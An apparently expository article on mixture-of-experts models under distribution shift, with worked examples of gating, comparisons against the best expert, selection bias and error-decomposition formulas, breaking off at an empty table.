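# Mixtures of Experts Under Distribution Shift: When They Beat Their Best Expert and Why They Can Be Steadier

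## Experts, gates and distribution shift

A mixture of experts is a machine-learning system that combines several models, called experts, using a function called the gate, which weights each expert according to the input. The experts usually have different strengths. For example, one may do well on photographs and another on sketches, or each may be trained on a different hospital's records. Developers build these systems for accuracy and, in the largest language models, to save computation. Models often lose accuracy under distribution shift, when the data they are used on differs from the data they were trained on, and another hope is that a system combining several different models might lose less. This hope involves two claims, that the mixture does better than its best expert and that its performance varies less from one test set to the next. Either can be true without the other.

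### The formula, worked by hand

For an input x, and experts f₁, f₂ and so on, the output of the mixture is

f(x) = Σₖ gₖ(x) fₖ(x), with every gₖ(x) ≥ 0 and Σₖ gₖ(x) = 1.

Here fₖ(x) is the prediction of expert k and gₖ(x) is the weight the gate gives it. Most gates compute a score for each expert and turn the scores into weights with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results.

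Suppose three experts, each from a different hospital, estimate the probability that a tissue slide contains a tumour. For one slide their estimates are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and the gate's scores are 1.79, 1.10 and 0. Raising e to those scores gives about 6, 3 and 1, and dividing by their sum gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The mixture's estimate is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.71. For a slide with staining typical of the third hospital, the same gate might give weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8.

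Soft routing averages the experts' outputs using weights like these, which depend on the input. Hard routing sends the input only to the highest-scoring expert. Top-k routing keeps the k highest-scoring experts and rescales their weights to add to one. A plain ensemble has no gate and gives every expert the same weight on every slide. The four rules give quite different answers on the first slide.

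| Rule | Weights | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Soft routing | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.71 |
| Top-2 routing | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.77 |
| Hard routing | 1, 0, 0 | 0.90 |
| Plain ensemble | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.53 |

Research in this field often measures quality by accuracy, loss and calibration. Accuracy is the share of cases the system gets right. Loss is a penalty for each prediction, averaged over the data. Common choices are the squared difference from the truth and the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the system gave to the true answer. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency. If a system is well calibrated, about 70% of the slides to which it gives a 70% chance of containing a tumour do contain one.

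If the slide contains a tumour, the cross-entropy loss is 0.11 with hard routing and 0.34 with soft routing. If the slide is healthy, the loss is 2.30 with hard routing and 1.24 with soft routing. Soft routing therefore has a slightly higher loss when the favoured expert is right and a much lower loss when that expert is wrong.

*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much input-dependent weights can matter, using experts that each output one constant whatever the input. Fixed weights can only combine these constants into another constant. With a softmax gate and enough experts, the same constants can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, and the paper proves that this still holds under top-k routing. It also bounds the error for a limited number of experts. For a target on the interval from 0 to 1 whose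 values lie between −1 and 1 and whose slope never exceeds 1, the best single constant can be off by as much as 0.5, while eight constant experts with two active at a time can keep the error to 0.125 or less. These results concern the best possible gate, and a gate fitted to one hospital's slides may be far from the best for another's.

### Experts that learn together and experts that learn apart

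*Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) proposed the method in its present form as a way to reduce interference. When one network has to learn several subtasks, adjustments that help with one tend to worsen its performance on another, which slows learning. The proposed system had several small expert networks and a gating network, and for each training case it adjusted only the experts responsible.

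When a mixture is trained on the error of its blended output, each expert learns to cancel the errors of the others. Suppose the right answer is 10, the gate gives each of two experts half the weight, and their outputs are 4 and 16. The blend is exactly 10, so its error is zero and training changes neither expert, although each is off by 6. Jacobs and colleagues replaced the error of the blend with the average of the experts' separate squared errors, weighted by the gate, which in this example is 36. Each expert must then learn to produce the whole answer. (In their simulations they used a logarithmic variant, because it corrects the best-fitting expert fastest.) The choice of loss still matters when comparing a mixture with its experts. Experts that learned only to cancel one another's errors may each be useless outside the mixture, so beating them is little evidence that the mixture is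 good.

The test was to classify four vowels from two resonance frequencies. The data came from 75 men, women and children, with 50 speakers used for training and the other 25 for testing. Mixtures of four or eight very simple experts classified 90% of the test cases correctly, as did ordinary single networks of similar size. The mixtures needed about 1,100 passes through the data, while the single networks needed 2,200 to 2,400. Testing on new speakers is a mild form of distribution shift, but the experiment is no evidence that gating helps with it, because accuracy was identical and the test speakers happened to be easier to classify than the training speakers.

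In that system the gate and the experts learned jointly, on the same data. The alternative is to train the experts first, freeze them and combine them afterwards. Hampshire and Waibel had already partly done this in 1989 by training each expert separately on a subtask chosen in advance. Joint training is often impractical. *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang, 2018) considers a learner with a good predictor for each of several source domains (the data distributions on which the experts learned) who cannot pool the data, for reasons such as privacy or storage.

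Freezing the experts preserves what each has learned but leaves all the adapting to the gate. *FlexOlmo*, a language model by Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), lets each data owner train an expert on private data alongside a frozen expert trained on public text. The owner also trains a short vector that represents the expert's domain, and the merged model's gate is a stack of these vectors. Across 31 tasks, the merged model scored on average 41% higher, in relative terms, than the public model alone. But each private expert was trained only alongside the public one, never with another owner's expert, so the scores of different owners' experts were not guaranteed to be comparable. Shi and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from every private expert's score, so that the gate chooses the public expert unless a private one scores higher by a margin.

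### Experts inside a single network

Most systems now called mixtures of experts use a different design, which dates from 2017, when Noam Shazeer and colleagues used top-k routing inside very large networks so that only a few experts had to run for each input. Total size could then grow while the computation per input stayed roughly constant. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) traces the designs that followed. GShard used two experts per token (a word or piece of a word) in a model of more than 600 billion parameters. Switch Transformer used only one, which takes less computation but is less tolerant of routing errors. Mixtral brought two-of-eight routing to openly available models. DeepSeekMoE split the experts into many smaller ones and added shared experts that run on every token. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model at the current scale,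 with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active at a time. It uses 16 of 896 routed experts per token.

In these models an expert is a small block within one layer of the network. Mu and Lin (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Mixture-of-Experts*, note that an expert could in principle be an independent model, but that developers usually build experts into particular layers of one model for efficiency. The same formula applies to each token at each of these layers, but fₖ(x) is now a list of intermediate numbers for later layers to process, which nobody can mark right or wrong.

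Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, tried to score experts as separately as possible, though they always tested a group of experts together with the rest of the network. They took a standard model with 128 experts per layer and kept only the experts most relevant to a given exam subject. Scores fell by about 10 percentage points with a quarter of the experts left, and by about 15 with an eighth left. One reason is that experts in standard models tend to specialise in things like prepositions and punctuation, which every subject needs. Wang and colleagues then trained a model of the same design in which all the tokens of a document had to draw on a common pool of experts. Its scores fell by about 1 point with a quarter of the experts left, and by about 3 with an eighth left.

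Developers also add a term to the training loss that trains the gate in such a layer to spread tokens evenly, because an overloaded expert holds up the processors waiting for it. Li points out that an even load improves speed but is not evidence of useful specialisation. A layer's routing weights are therefore a poor guide to which expert is better on an input.

Only a model-level mixture can be compared directly with its best expert, because its experts are complete predictors that a tester can score alone. A layer-level mixture has no best expert to beat, so it is usually compared with another whole network that uses similar computing resources, which is a comparison of architectures. FlexOlmo falls between the two because it routes inside layers, but each private expert paired with the public one makes a working language model that a tester can score.

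### Four kinds of shift

P(x, y) is the distribution of inputs x together with their correct answers y. It factors into the frequency of inputs, P(x), and the distribution of answers given the input, P(y|x), or into the frequency of answers, P(y), and the distribution of inputs given the answer, P(x|y). Two kinds of shift come from changing one factor and holding the other factor in the same pair fixed.

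When only the inputs shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. A lorry is still a lorry at night, but the model was not trained on images of lorries in the dark. The gate was not trained on such images either, and it uses the same image to weight the experts, so it may favour the wrong one.

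When label frequencies shift, P(y) changes but P(x|y) stays the same. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, give the example of a disease that is more common at one hospital than another but has the same symptoms at both. Suppose a symptom appears in 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. If 20% of patients are sick, a patient with the symptom has a 67% probability of having the disease. If 2% are sick, the probability is 14%. A model trained in the first setting that still predicts 67% in the second is miscalibrated, though it may still rank patients in the right order. Butler and colleagues warn of this problem when a model moves from hospital to primary care, where patients tend to be less ill.

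The other two kinds concern the relation between the test data and the source domains. In a new mixture of known domains, the test data come from the same sources as the training data, in different proportions. Hoffman and colleagues give the example of a seller with separate models of customer opinion for televisions, laptops and CD players, who now needs predictions for electronics in general. Changing the proportions alone can change a model's accuracy a lot. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, reports a model that identifies land use in satellite images with 55.3% accuracy in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. On a test set with nine American images for every African one, it would score 53%. With the proportions reversed, the same model would score 35%. For a mixture with an expert for each source, this is the easiest of the four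 kinds, since every input resembles data that some expert was trained on.

The last kind of shift is to a domain no expert has seen. Koh and colleagues test tumour detectors on slides from a hospital outside the training set, and animal recognition on photographs from cameras in new places. In practice, these kinds of shift occur together. The satellite data, for instance, cover new years and have new regional proportions, and Butler and colleagues consider combined shifts the norm in healthcare.

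They also describe a hypothetical sepsis model that fails at a second hospital because the monitors there record the same patient differently. Its developers try reweighting the training data, which barely helps, because they need to recalibrate the measurements instead. Changing the weights on a set of experts would do no better if all of them had learned from the old monitors. The gate's weights would still add to one, because the formula doesn't let it reject every expert.

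## What counts as beating the best expert, and what counts as being steadier

In this invented example, three experts are evaluated on the same three test sets, and each is the most accurate on a different one. A gate with hard routing sends 75% of the inputs in each test set to the most accurate expert for that set and splits the remaining 25% evenly between the other two. If the gate's mistakes are unrelated to how hard an input is, each expert does as well on the inputs it receives as on the whole test set. On test set 1, where the best expert's accuracy is 92% and the others' are 65% and 72%, the gate's accuracy is then 0.75 × 92 + 0.125 × 65 + 0.125 × 72 = 86.1%.

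| | Test set 1 | Test set 2 | Test set 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 92 | 60 | 70 | 74.0 |
| Expert B | 65 | 90 | 68 | 74.3 |
| Expert C | 72 | 71 | 88 | 77.0 |
| Gate | 86.1 | 83.9 | 83.3 | 84.4 |

On every test set, some expert beats the gate, yet the gate's mean across the test sets is more than seven points above that of any expert. Whether the gate beats "the best expert" therefore depends on whether the term means the best expert on each test set, as when results are reported separately, or the best single expert overall, as when the test sets are merged in equal parts.

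### Five comparators

The easiest comparator to beat is the average expert, which is the mean of the experts' scores and also the expected score from picking an expert at random for each input. In the example it scores 76.3, 73.7 and 75.3, with a mean of 75.1. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for systems that route questions between language models, uses a random router of this kind as its lower bound. Beating the average expert shows only that the gate has some information about which expert suits which input.

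The best fixed expert is the one a developer picks before testing and uses on every test set. A developer without a gate would deploy this expert, so it is the natural baseline for deciding whether a gate is worth building. It is usually harder to beat than the average expert, though not always under distribution shift. For example, if the developer's own data resembled test set 1, they would pick A, whose mean of 74.0 is lower than the 75.1 expected from picking an expert at random.

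The hindsight-best expert is the one that turns out to score highest on a particular test set. In the example, it is A on the first test set with a score of 92, B on the second with 90, and C on the third with 88. On the merged test set, it is C with 77.

The usual terms for the best expert don't distinguish between choosing it before testing and choosing it after. Research on algorithm selection, which is about picking the right program for each instance of a problem, has long used the "single best solver" as a baseline. In *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (2018), this is the program that does best on the training instances. In *ASlib* (2015), a library of test problems for the same field, it is the program that does best on the whole dataset. The two definitions nearly agree when training and test data are alike, but under shift they can pick out different programs.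 In LLMRouterBench, Li and colleagues also choose the "best single" model in hindsight, taking the one with the highest average accuracy over all their datasets.

A selector that knows the test set has a further advantage, because it is told which test set each input comes from and uses the hindsight-best expert for that set. On a single test set, it matches the hindsight-best expert. On the merged test set, it can switch between experts, so it scores 90 while C scores 77. A real gate has to infer the kind of data from the input itself, and the gate in the example scores 84.4.

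The hardest comparator is the per-input oracle, an imaginary selector that answers correctly whenever at least one expert does. Its score depends on how the experts' errors overlap, so the accuracies in the table aren't enough to calculate it. On test set 1, expert A fails on 8% of the inputs, so the oracle scores 92% if B and C also fail on all of those, and 100% if B or C is right on each of them. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) proves that the oracle's advantage over the truly best single model equals the probability that this model is wrong while some other model is right.

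No gate can see which answers are correct before the experts have given them, so Shihab and colleagues add a more realistic standard, the best possible router that is given only a stated signal, such as the text of a question. If the signal is just the name of the test set, this router is the selector that knows the test set. That selector can score far below the oracle (73.1% against 91.6% among the smaller models in LLMRouterBench).

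The oracle is an upper bound on performance only for hard routing. A soft mixture can in principle beat it, because the errors of two wrong experts can cancel out when averaged.

### Mean, worst case, spread and regret

A comparison across several test sets also needs a way to summarise the scores, usually the mean. The worst case is the lowest score on any test set, and it matters most when success in one place does not make up for failure in another. For this reason, the satellite benchmark of Koh and colleagues, which has a large gap between the Americas and Africa, ranks models by their accuracy in the worst region. Spread here means the highest score minus the lowest. Regret is how far a system falls short of the hindsight-best expert on a test set.

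The next table adds two systems to the example. One picks an expert at random for each input, and the other is a poor model that scores 50 everywhere.

| System | Mean | Worst case | Spread | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 74.0 | 60 | 32 | 30 |
| Expert B | 74.3 | 65 | 25 | 27 |
| Expert C | 77.0 | 71 | 17 | 20 |
| Random expert | 75.1 | 73.7 | 2.7 | 16.3 |
| Gate | 84.4 | 83.3 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
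| Poor model | 50.0 | 50 | 0 | 42 |

By spread alone, the poor model is the best system in the table, because it is equally bad on every test set. The random choice is also slightly steadier than the gate, and its worst case is better than any single expert's, although it uses no information about the inputs. Mixing several experts evens out their results across test sets, which lowers the best results as well as raising the worst. A small spread is good only when the mean and the worst case are also good, as they are for the gate.

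Regret and worst-case score measure different things. Suppose no expert scores above 40 on some hard test set. A system that scores 40 there has a low worst-case score but no regret, since no available expert would have done better. Expert C's lowest score is on test set 2, but its largest regret is on test set 1, where A scored 20 points higher. The table gives the largest regret instead of the average because the hindsight-best scores average 90 for every system, so average regret is always 90 minus the mean score.

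Algorithm selection has a related measure, the share of the gap between the single best solver and the oracle that a selector closes. The 2015 competitions scored the oracle 0 and the single best solver 1, and the organisers reversed the scale in 2017. If the selector that knows the test set replaces the oracle, the gate in the example closes (84.4 − 77) / (90 − 77), or 57%, of the gap. The measure makes it easier to compare results across problems, but Shihab and colleagues warn that it becomes unstable when the gap is small.

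The gate's good results depend on the assumption about its mistakes. If it misroutes inputs at random, its mean stays above C's until its routing accuracy falls to about 42%. It can do worse if the mistakes fall on inputs that A gets right. On test set 1, the gate picks an expert other than A for 25% of the inputs. If A was right on all of those and the chosen experts were wrong, the gate would score 92 − 25 = 67 with the same routing accuracy of 75%. So routing accuracy alone is not enough to predict a gate's score.

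### Choosing the best expert before testing

Developers normally pick the best fixed expert using validation data from the training distribution, so the choice is good only if the experts' ranking on that data still holds after the shift.

For a while, the evidence suggested that models that do better before a shift usually do better after it too. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained thousands of models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and compared their accuracy on the training distribution with their accuracy on shifted data. After they rescaled the accuracies to stretch the ranges near 0% and 100%, the results fell close to a straight line. The line explained 99.7% of the variation for 1,060 image classifiers tested on a newly collected version of their benchmark, and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. All the models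 lost accuracy, but their ranking stayed nearly the same.

Miller and colleagues also give a simple mathematical case in which this must happen. Two classes of points are scattered around two centres, and the classifiers are linear. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres by a factor α, multiplies the scatter by a factor γ, and also pushes the centres in a random direction. With many thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to whatever a given classifier measures, so the push has almost no effect on it. Writing Φ⁻¹ for the rescaling, the result is

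Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy).

If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 95% accuracy falls to about 87.5% and one with 90% falls to about 81.5%, so their order stays the same. The argument fails if the shift is related to the features on which the classifiers differ, because the shift then lowers the accuracy of some classifiers much more than others.

Something similar seems to happen with the tumour slides mentioned earlier. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a new hospital. A developer could not tell from validation accuracy which of those models would do well there.

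Later work suggests that such cases are easy to miss. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and searched the shifted test data for groups of examples on which the models with better validation results did worse. One test set had 71,433 chest X-rays from a hospital system outside the training data. Across models, the correlation between accuracy before and after the shift was 0.86 on the whole set but −0.60 on a group of 55,000 of the images.

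A search like this could find patterns in noise, so Salaudeen and colleagues used some models to choose the group and others to measure the correlation. Random groups also kept the strong positive correlation. The effect is therefore real, though its size depends on the data. In a dataset of object pictures in different artistic styles, the largest such group was only 6% of the test images. The search shows that a new hospital with an unusual mix of patients could reverse the ranking even if the average over all hospitals does not. It does not show how often a developer would meet such a group, because it looked for the worst ones.

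The benchmarks may be part of the reason rankings looked so stable. A spurious correlation is a shortcut that works in the training data and fails elsewhere, such as a scanner's markings that happen to go with a diagnosis. According to *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, in most of the leading test sets for shifted data, such correlations don't change in ways that would hurt models relying on them. Bad labels can also disrupt the usual pattern. The experiments in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) include satellite images with errors deliberately added to the labels. When models trained long enough to fit the wrong labels, higher accuracy on the old distribution went with lower accuracy on the new one. Stopping the training earlier restored the usual pattern.

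In drug discovery, the ranking of models can reverse from one kind of shift to another. *Beyond Random Splits* (Chung, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 model designs that predict how strongly a molecule binds to a protein. It tested them under four kinds of shift: molecules with new core structures, molecules unlike those in training, proteins unlike those in training, and new molecules and new proteins together. Of the 66 pairs of designs, only 7 changed order between the first two tests, but 51 changed order between the first and the last. One design ranked first on the validation data for three of the shifts and last on the validation data for the other.

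Chung and colleagues trained every design from scratch for each kind of shift, so they compared designs rather than trained models, and their result is indirect evidence about frozen experts. It still suggests a use for a gate. They propose measuring how similar a new molecule and a new protein are to the training data, and choosing the model based on those two measurements.

The study by Miller and colleagues is also weaker evidence about mixtures of experts than it might seem, because most of their models learned from the same distribution and differed in design, size or training time. When experts learn from different source domains, as they often do, there is no single old distribution on which to rank them. An expert trained on photographs and another trained on sketches will probably swap ranks when the test set changes from one to the other, as in the example table.

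Better ways to choose a fixed expert would make that expert a stronger comparator. *STAMP* (2026) ranks models without any data from the new distribution, based on the idea that a robust model should respond consistently to inputs that mean the same thing. Across 27 image models, one version of its score had a rank correlation of 0.984 with accuracy on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of ordinary objects. If such methods also prove reliable for experts from different source domains, a gate will lose some of its advantage over a fixed choice.

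### What a gate can add when the ranking is stable

If one expert is best on every test set, choosing an expert separately for each test set is no better than always using that one. Any gain from the gate must then come from differences between inputs within a test set.

Such differences can exist even when the ranking never changes. Suppose one expert always scores 90 and another always scores 80. If the weaker expert is right only on inputs where the stronger one is also right, no hard gate can score above 90. If it is right on every input the stronger one gets wrong, a perfect gate scores 100. A developer cannot tell from the scores alone which case applies.

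*When is Routing Meaningful?* (Huot, Kaisers and Lapata, 2026) proposes a measure of diversity for language models, based on which test questions each model gets right. For three models, diversity is zero when they all succeed on exactly the same questions and highest when each succeeds only where the others fail. Adding a copy of an existing model does not raise it. In two existing collections of models, fewer than ten models had most of the available diversity in one, and four did in the other. Synthetic experts designed for different roles were much more diverse than the same number of ordinary models. A large pool of general-purpose models may therefore offer a gate less diversity than its size suggests.

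### Naming the best expert after testing

A researcher can avoid unreliable validation data by choosing the winner from the test results instead. But the winner's score is then likely to be too high. A model comes first partly because it is good and partly because the test happened to suit it. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that this happens even if nobody cheats, the test questions are new to the models, and each model is tested only once.

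de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, work out the size of the effect. Suppose K models are equally good and take the same test of n questions. If their scores vary roughly like normal random numbers and their errors are independent, the winner's average score is too high by about

g(K) × σ / √n,

where σ is the standard deviation of the score on one question and g(K) is the expected highest value among K standard normal random numbers. For 20 models g is about 1.87, and at 80% accuracy σ is 0.4. On a test of 1,000 questions the winner will appear to score about 82.4%, although every model's true accuracy is 80%. With 10,000 questions the excess is about 0.7 points. In practice it is often smaller, because models tend to fail on the same questions and so their scores move together. It is also smaller when one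 model really is better than the others.

For a mixture, this bias can favor either the experts or the gate. It favors the experts when a researcher compares one gate with whichever of 20 experts did best in hindsight, and it favors the gate when the researcher tries 20 gates and reports only the best.

Pereira, Ransom and Mitchell (2026), in *When Are Predictions Enough?*, deliberately chose the first kind of unfairness. They tested whether combining the internal features of 21 frozen detectors of faked images works better than combining only their final predictions. Their baseline was whichever of about 20 prediction-based methods did best on the test data. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random genuine image. For six detectors of different designs, combining features was still ahead by an average of 0.081, and it was ahead on seven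 of eight image generators that the combining system had not trained on. In another version of the test, where some test images had also appeared in the training data, weaker baselines exaggerated the advantage by up to 0.172. For real use, Pereira and colleagues advise choosing the method from training and validation data only.

Choosing the winner after testing also makes the usual confidence intervals wrong, because they assume the researcher fixed the comparison beforehand. Shihab and colleagues correct for this by computing a separate, wider interval for the oracle and for each model, then taking the smallest and largest gaps that the intervals allow. On a set of 300 science questions, the oracle was 9.7 points ahead of the best of eight models. The usual interval for this gap ran from 6.6 to 13.6 points, and the corrected one from 1.6 to 18.1. A simpler remedy is to choose the baseline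 on one half of the data and compare on the other half, where the usual methods are valid.

Chance distorts the measures of steadiness as well. The worst of several scores tends to be too low, for the same reason that the best tends to be too high, so the spread between them tends to be too large. Consider a perfectly steady system, with a true accuracy of 80% on each of ten test sets. If each test set has 100 examples, the highest and lowest scores will typically differ by about 12 points. With 10,000 examples in each, the gap will be about 1.2 points. Small test sets also make accurate systems look steadier, because a score near 95% varies less by chance than a score near 70%. A mixture can therefore look steadier than its experts only because it is more accurate.

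## When combining experts beats the best of them

For a system that predicts a number and is scored by squared error, an exact formula gives the gain from combining experts. Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published it in 1994. Take one input with true answer y, and write fₖ for the prediction of expert k, gₖ for its weight and f for the blend. Each expert's error then splits into three parts:

(fₖ − y)² = (fₖ − f)² + 2(fₖ − f)(f − y) + (f − y)².

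Now multiply by the weights and add up over the experts. The middle parts add to zero, because f is the weighted average of the fₖ, so the weighted distances above and below it cancel. What remains can be rearranged as

(f − y)² = Σₖ gₖ(fₖ − y)² − Σₖ gₖ(fₖ − f)².

The combined error equals the experts' weighted average error minus their disagreement, which is the weighted average squared distance of their predictions from the combined prediction. The formula only requires the weights to add to one for each input, so the gate can change them from one input to the next. *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?* (Veselý and Jitaru, 2026) uses the formula in this form.

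Disagreement is never negative, so the combination's error is never larger than the weighted average of its experts' errors. This holds for any input and any gate, however bad. But that average can be much larger than the best expert's error. In the next table, the true answer is 10 and two experts have equal weights.

| Predictions | Blend | Experts' errors | Average error | Disagreement | Combined error |
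|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 13 | 10.5 | 4 and 9 | 6.5 | 6.25 | 0.25 |
| 12 and 16 | 14 | 4 and 36 | 20 | 4 | 16 |

The better expert has an error of 4 in both rows. The blend of 8 and 13 beats it because one expert is too low and the other too high. The blend of 12 and 16 has four times the error of the better expert, and no other weights would beat that expert, since every blend of 12 and 16 is at least 12. In general, a combination beats the best expert when the disagreement is larger than the gap between the weighted average error and the best expert's error. That gap is 2.5 in the top row and 16 in the bottom row. The same rule holds for a whole test set if each term is averaged over the inputs.

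The disagreement term doesn't contain y, so a hospital could measure it on new patients before anyone knows their diagnoses. Since the combined error cannot be negative, the experts' weighted average error must be at least as large as their disagreement. Strong disagreement on new data therefore proves that the experts are doing badly there on average, but they can also do badly while agreeing, because they may all be making the same mistake.

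### Combining probabilities

Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, prove a formula of the same shape for a whole family of losses, as long as the combining rule matches the loss. For squared error the matching rule is the ordinary average. For cross-entropy it is the normalised geometric mean. For each class, the system multiplies the experts' probabilities, each raised to the power of the expert's weight, and then rescales the results to add to one. If F is the combined distribution,

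CE(F) = Σₖ gₖ CE(fₖ) − Σₖ gₖ KL(F ‖ fₖ).

CE is the cross-entropy loss. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero only when they are identical.

Many systems use the ordinary average of the probabilities instead. Wood and colleagues prove that its cross-entropy is also never above the experts' average, but the size of the gain then depends on the right answer. Suppose two experts with equal weights put the probability of a tumour at 0.70 and 0.97. The ordinary average is 0.835 and the geometric mean is 0.897. These are the losses:

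| Truth | Better expert | Experts' average | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 0.030 | 0.194 | 0.180 | 0.109 |
| Healthy | 1.204 | 2.355 | 1.802 | 2.271 |

The geometric mean gains about 0.085 over the experts' average whether or not there is a tumour. The ordinary average gains only 0.013 if there is a tumour but 0.553 if there isn't, so it protects more when the experts are confident and wrong.

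The better expert wins in both rows. With two classes, it always wins on a single input, because both rules give a probability between those of the two experts. A combination can then beat the best expert overall only if different experts are better on different inputs. With three classes, the geometric mean can beat both experts on a single input. Suppose the first class is correct, and one expert gives the classes 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 while the other gives 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45. The geometric mean gives the first class 0.51, because each expert has nearly ruled out a different wrong answer.

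### Why accuracy has no such guarantee

Squared error and cross-entropy are convex, so the loss of an averaged prediction is never more than the average of the individual losses. Accuracy doesn't have this property. Suppose three classifiers vote on 100 inputs. On 40 inputs all three are right, and on the other 60 exactly two are wrong and give the same wrong answer. If the errors are split evenly among the classifiers, each scores 60%, but the majority vote scores 40%.

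Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023) note in *When are ensembles really effective?* that the error rate of a majority vote can be up to twice the average error rate of the voters, and that artificial cases reach this limit. Averaging probabilities can also give a wrong answer when most of the experts are right. If two experts give the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.6 and a third gives it 0.1, the average is 0.43. The combined answer is therefore wrong, although its cross-entropy of 0.84 is better than the experts' average of 1.11.

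Theisen and colleagues propose a condition, called competence, that rules out such cases. Inputs on which the vote is narrowly right must be at least as common as inputs on which it is narrowly wrong, however widely one defines "narrowly". They prove that a competent group's vote is never worse than its average member. The condition held in all their tests, which ranged from image recognition to language tasks. However, they checked it on held-out data, and a shift that misleads most of the experts on the same inputs could break it.

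How much a competent group gains from voting depends on how often its members disagree relative to how often they err. Let R be the share of inputs on which two randomly drawn members disagree, divided by the members' average error rate. With two classes, voting reduces the average error by a fraction between R − 1 and R. If the average member is wrong on 20% of inputs and two members disagree on 10%, R is 0.5, so voting can remove at most half of the average error. Theisen and colleagues found that ensembles of neural networks large enough to fit their training data perfectly tended to have R below 1 and gained much less from voting than ensembles of decision trees did.

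Wood and colleagues also prove that no combining rule has a gain in accuracy that can be calculated from the predictions alone. A hospital with only unlabelled data can therefore see that its classifiers disagree, but not whether the disagreement makes the combined answers more accurate.

### Two routes to a gain

With a convex loss, the combined error can fall when the experts disagree more or when the better ones get more weight. Averaging relies on disagreement, while gating can also lower the weighted average of the experts' errors. To compare the two methods, suppose the right answer is 10 for each of two inputs. Expert A predicts 8 and then 16, and expert B predicts 13 and then 12. The soft gate in the table gives A a weight of 0.7 on the first input and B a weight of 0.9 on the second. The errors in the table are totals over the two inputs.

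| Rule | Weighted expert error | Disagreement | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A alone | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Expert B alone | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Equal weights | 26.5 | 10.25 | 16.25 |
| Hard gate, always right | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Soft gate | 12.7 | 6.69 | 6.01 |

Equal weights have the most disagreement but still do worse than expert B, because half the weight goes to A's bad prediction on the second input. The hard gate has the lowest weighted error, but it gives one expert all the weight on each input, so the disagreement is zero and the system can only match the better expert. The soft gate has a higher weighted error than the hard gate, but its disagreement more than offsets the difference, so its overall error is lower.

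Veselý and Jitaru measured both terms in mixtures of small networks trained on two image-recognition tasks (everyday objects and digits) and two regression tasks (bike-sharing data and energy production). They compared equal weights, a single gate, and groups of up to 32 gates whose weights they averaged. Each mixture had 2 to 32 experts, trained together with the gates. The validation data were a random 15% of each dataset, so there was no distribution shift.

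Veselý and Jitaru found that equal weights did worse than a learned gate on all four tasks. The largest difference they report between equal weights and one gate was 20%, on the digits. On the other three tasks, extra gates lowered the loss further, by about 10% for the bike data and less for the other two, with little improvement beyond about 16 gates. As they added gates, the weights became more even and the experts disagreed more, but the individual experts got worse, which cancelled part of the gain.

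Another of their experiments comes closer to comparing soft and hard gates. In the regression tasks, combining the gates' weights by geometric mean put nearly all the weight for each input on one expert. The ordinary average spread the weight more and did better on three of the four tasks, by about 12% on the bike data and 2% on the other two. Veselý and Jitaru cautiously suggest that the geometric mean makes too little use of experts that complement each other. This fits the decomposition, although the experts also learned differently in the two versions.

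The study provides less evidence about whether a mixture can beat its best expert. Its baselines were equal weights and a single gate. The experts learned jointly, so each version had its own. The results support learned weights over equal ones on familiar data, where a gate should do best.

### How correlated the errors can be

Over many inputs, a combination gains most when its experts tend to make different errors. Suppose two experts have errors that average zero, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ. If the first has weight α, the variance of the combined error, which here is also the mean squared error, is

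α²σ₁² + (1 − α)²σ₂² + 2α(1 − α)ρσ₁σ₂.

The weight that makes this smallest is

α* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

*Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) derives the condition for a gain by requiring α* to lie between 0 and 1. If the first expert is better, ρ must be less than σ₁/σ₂. With standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, ρ must be less than 1/1.5, or about 0.67. The better expert alone has a variance of 1, and the combinations compare with it as follows.

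| Correlation | Variance, equal weights | Best weight on the better expert | Variance, best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
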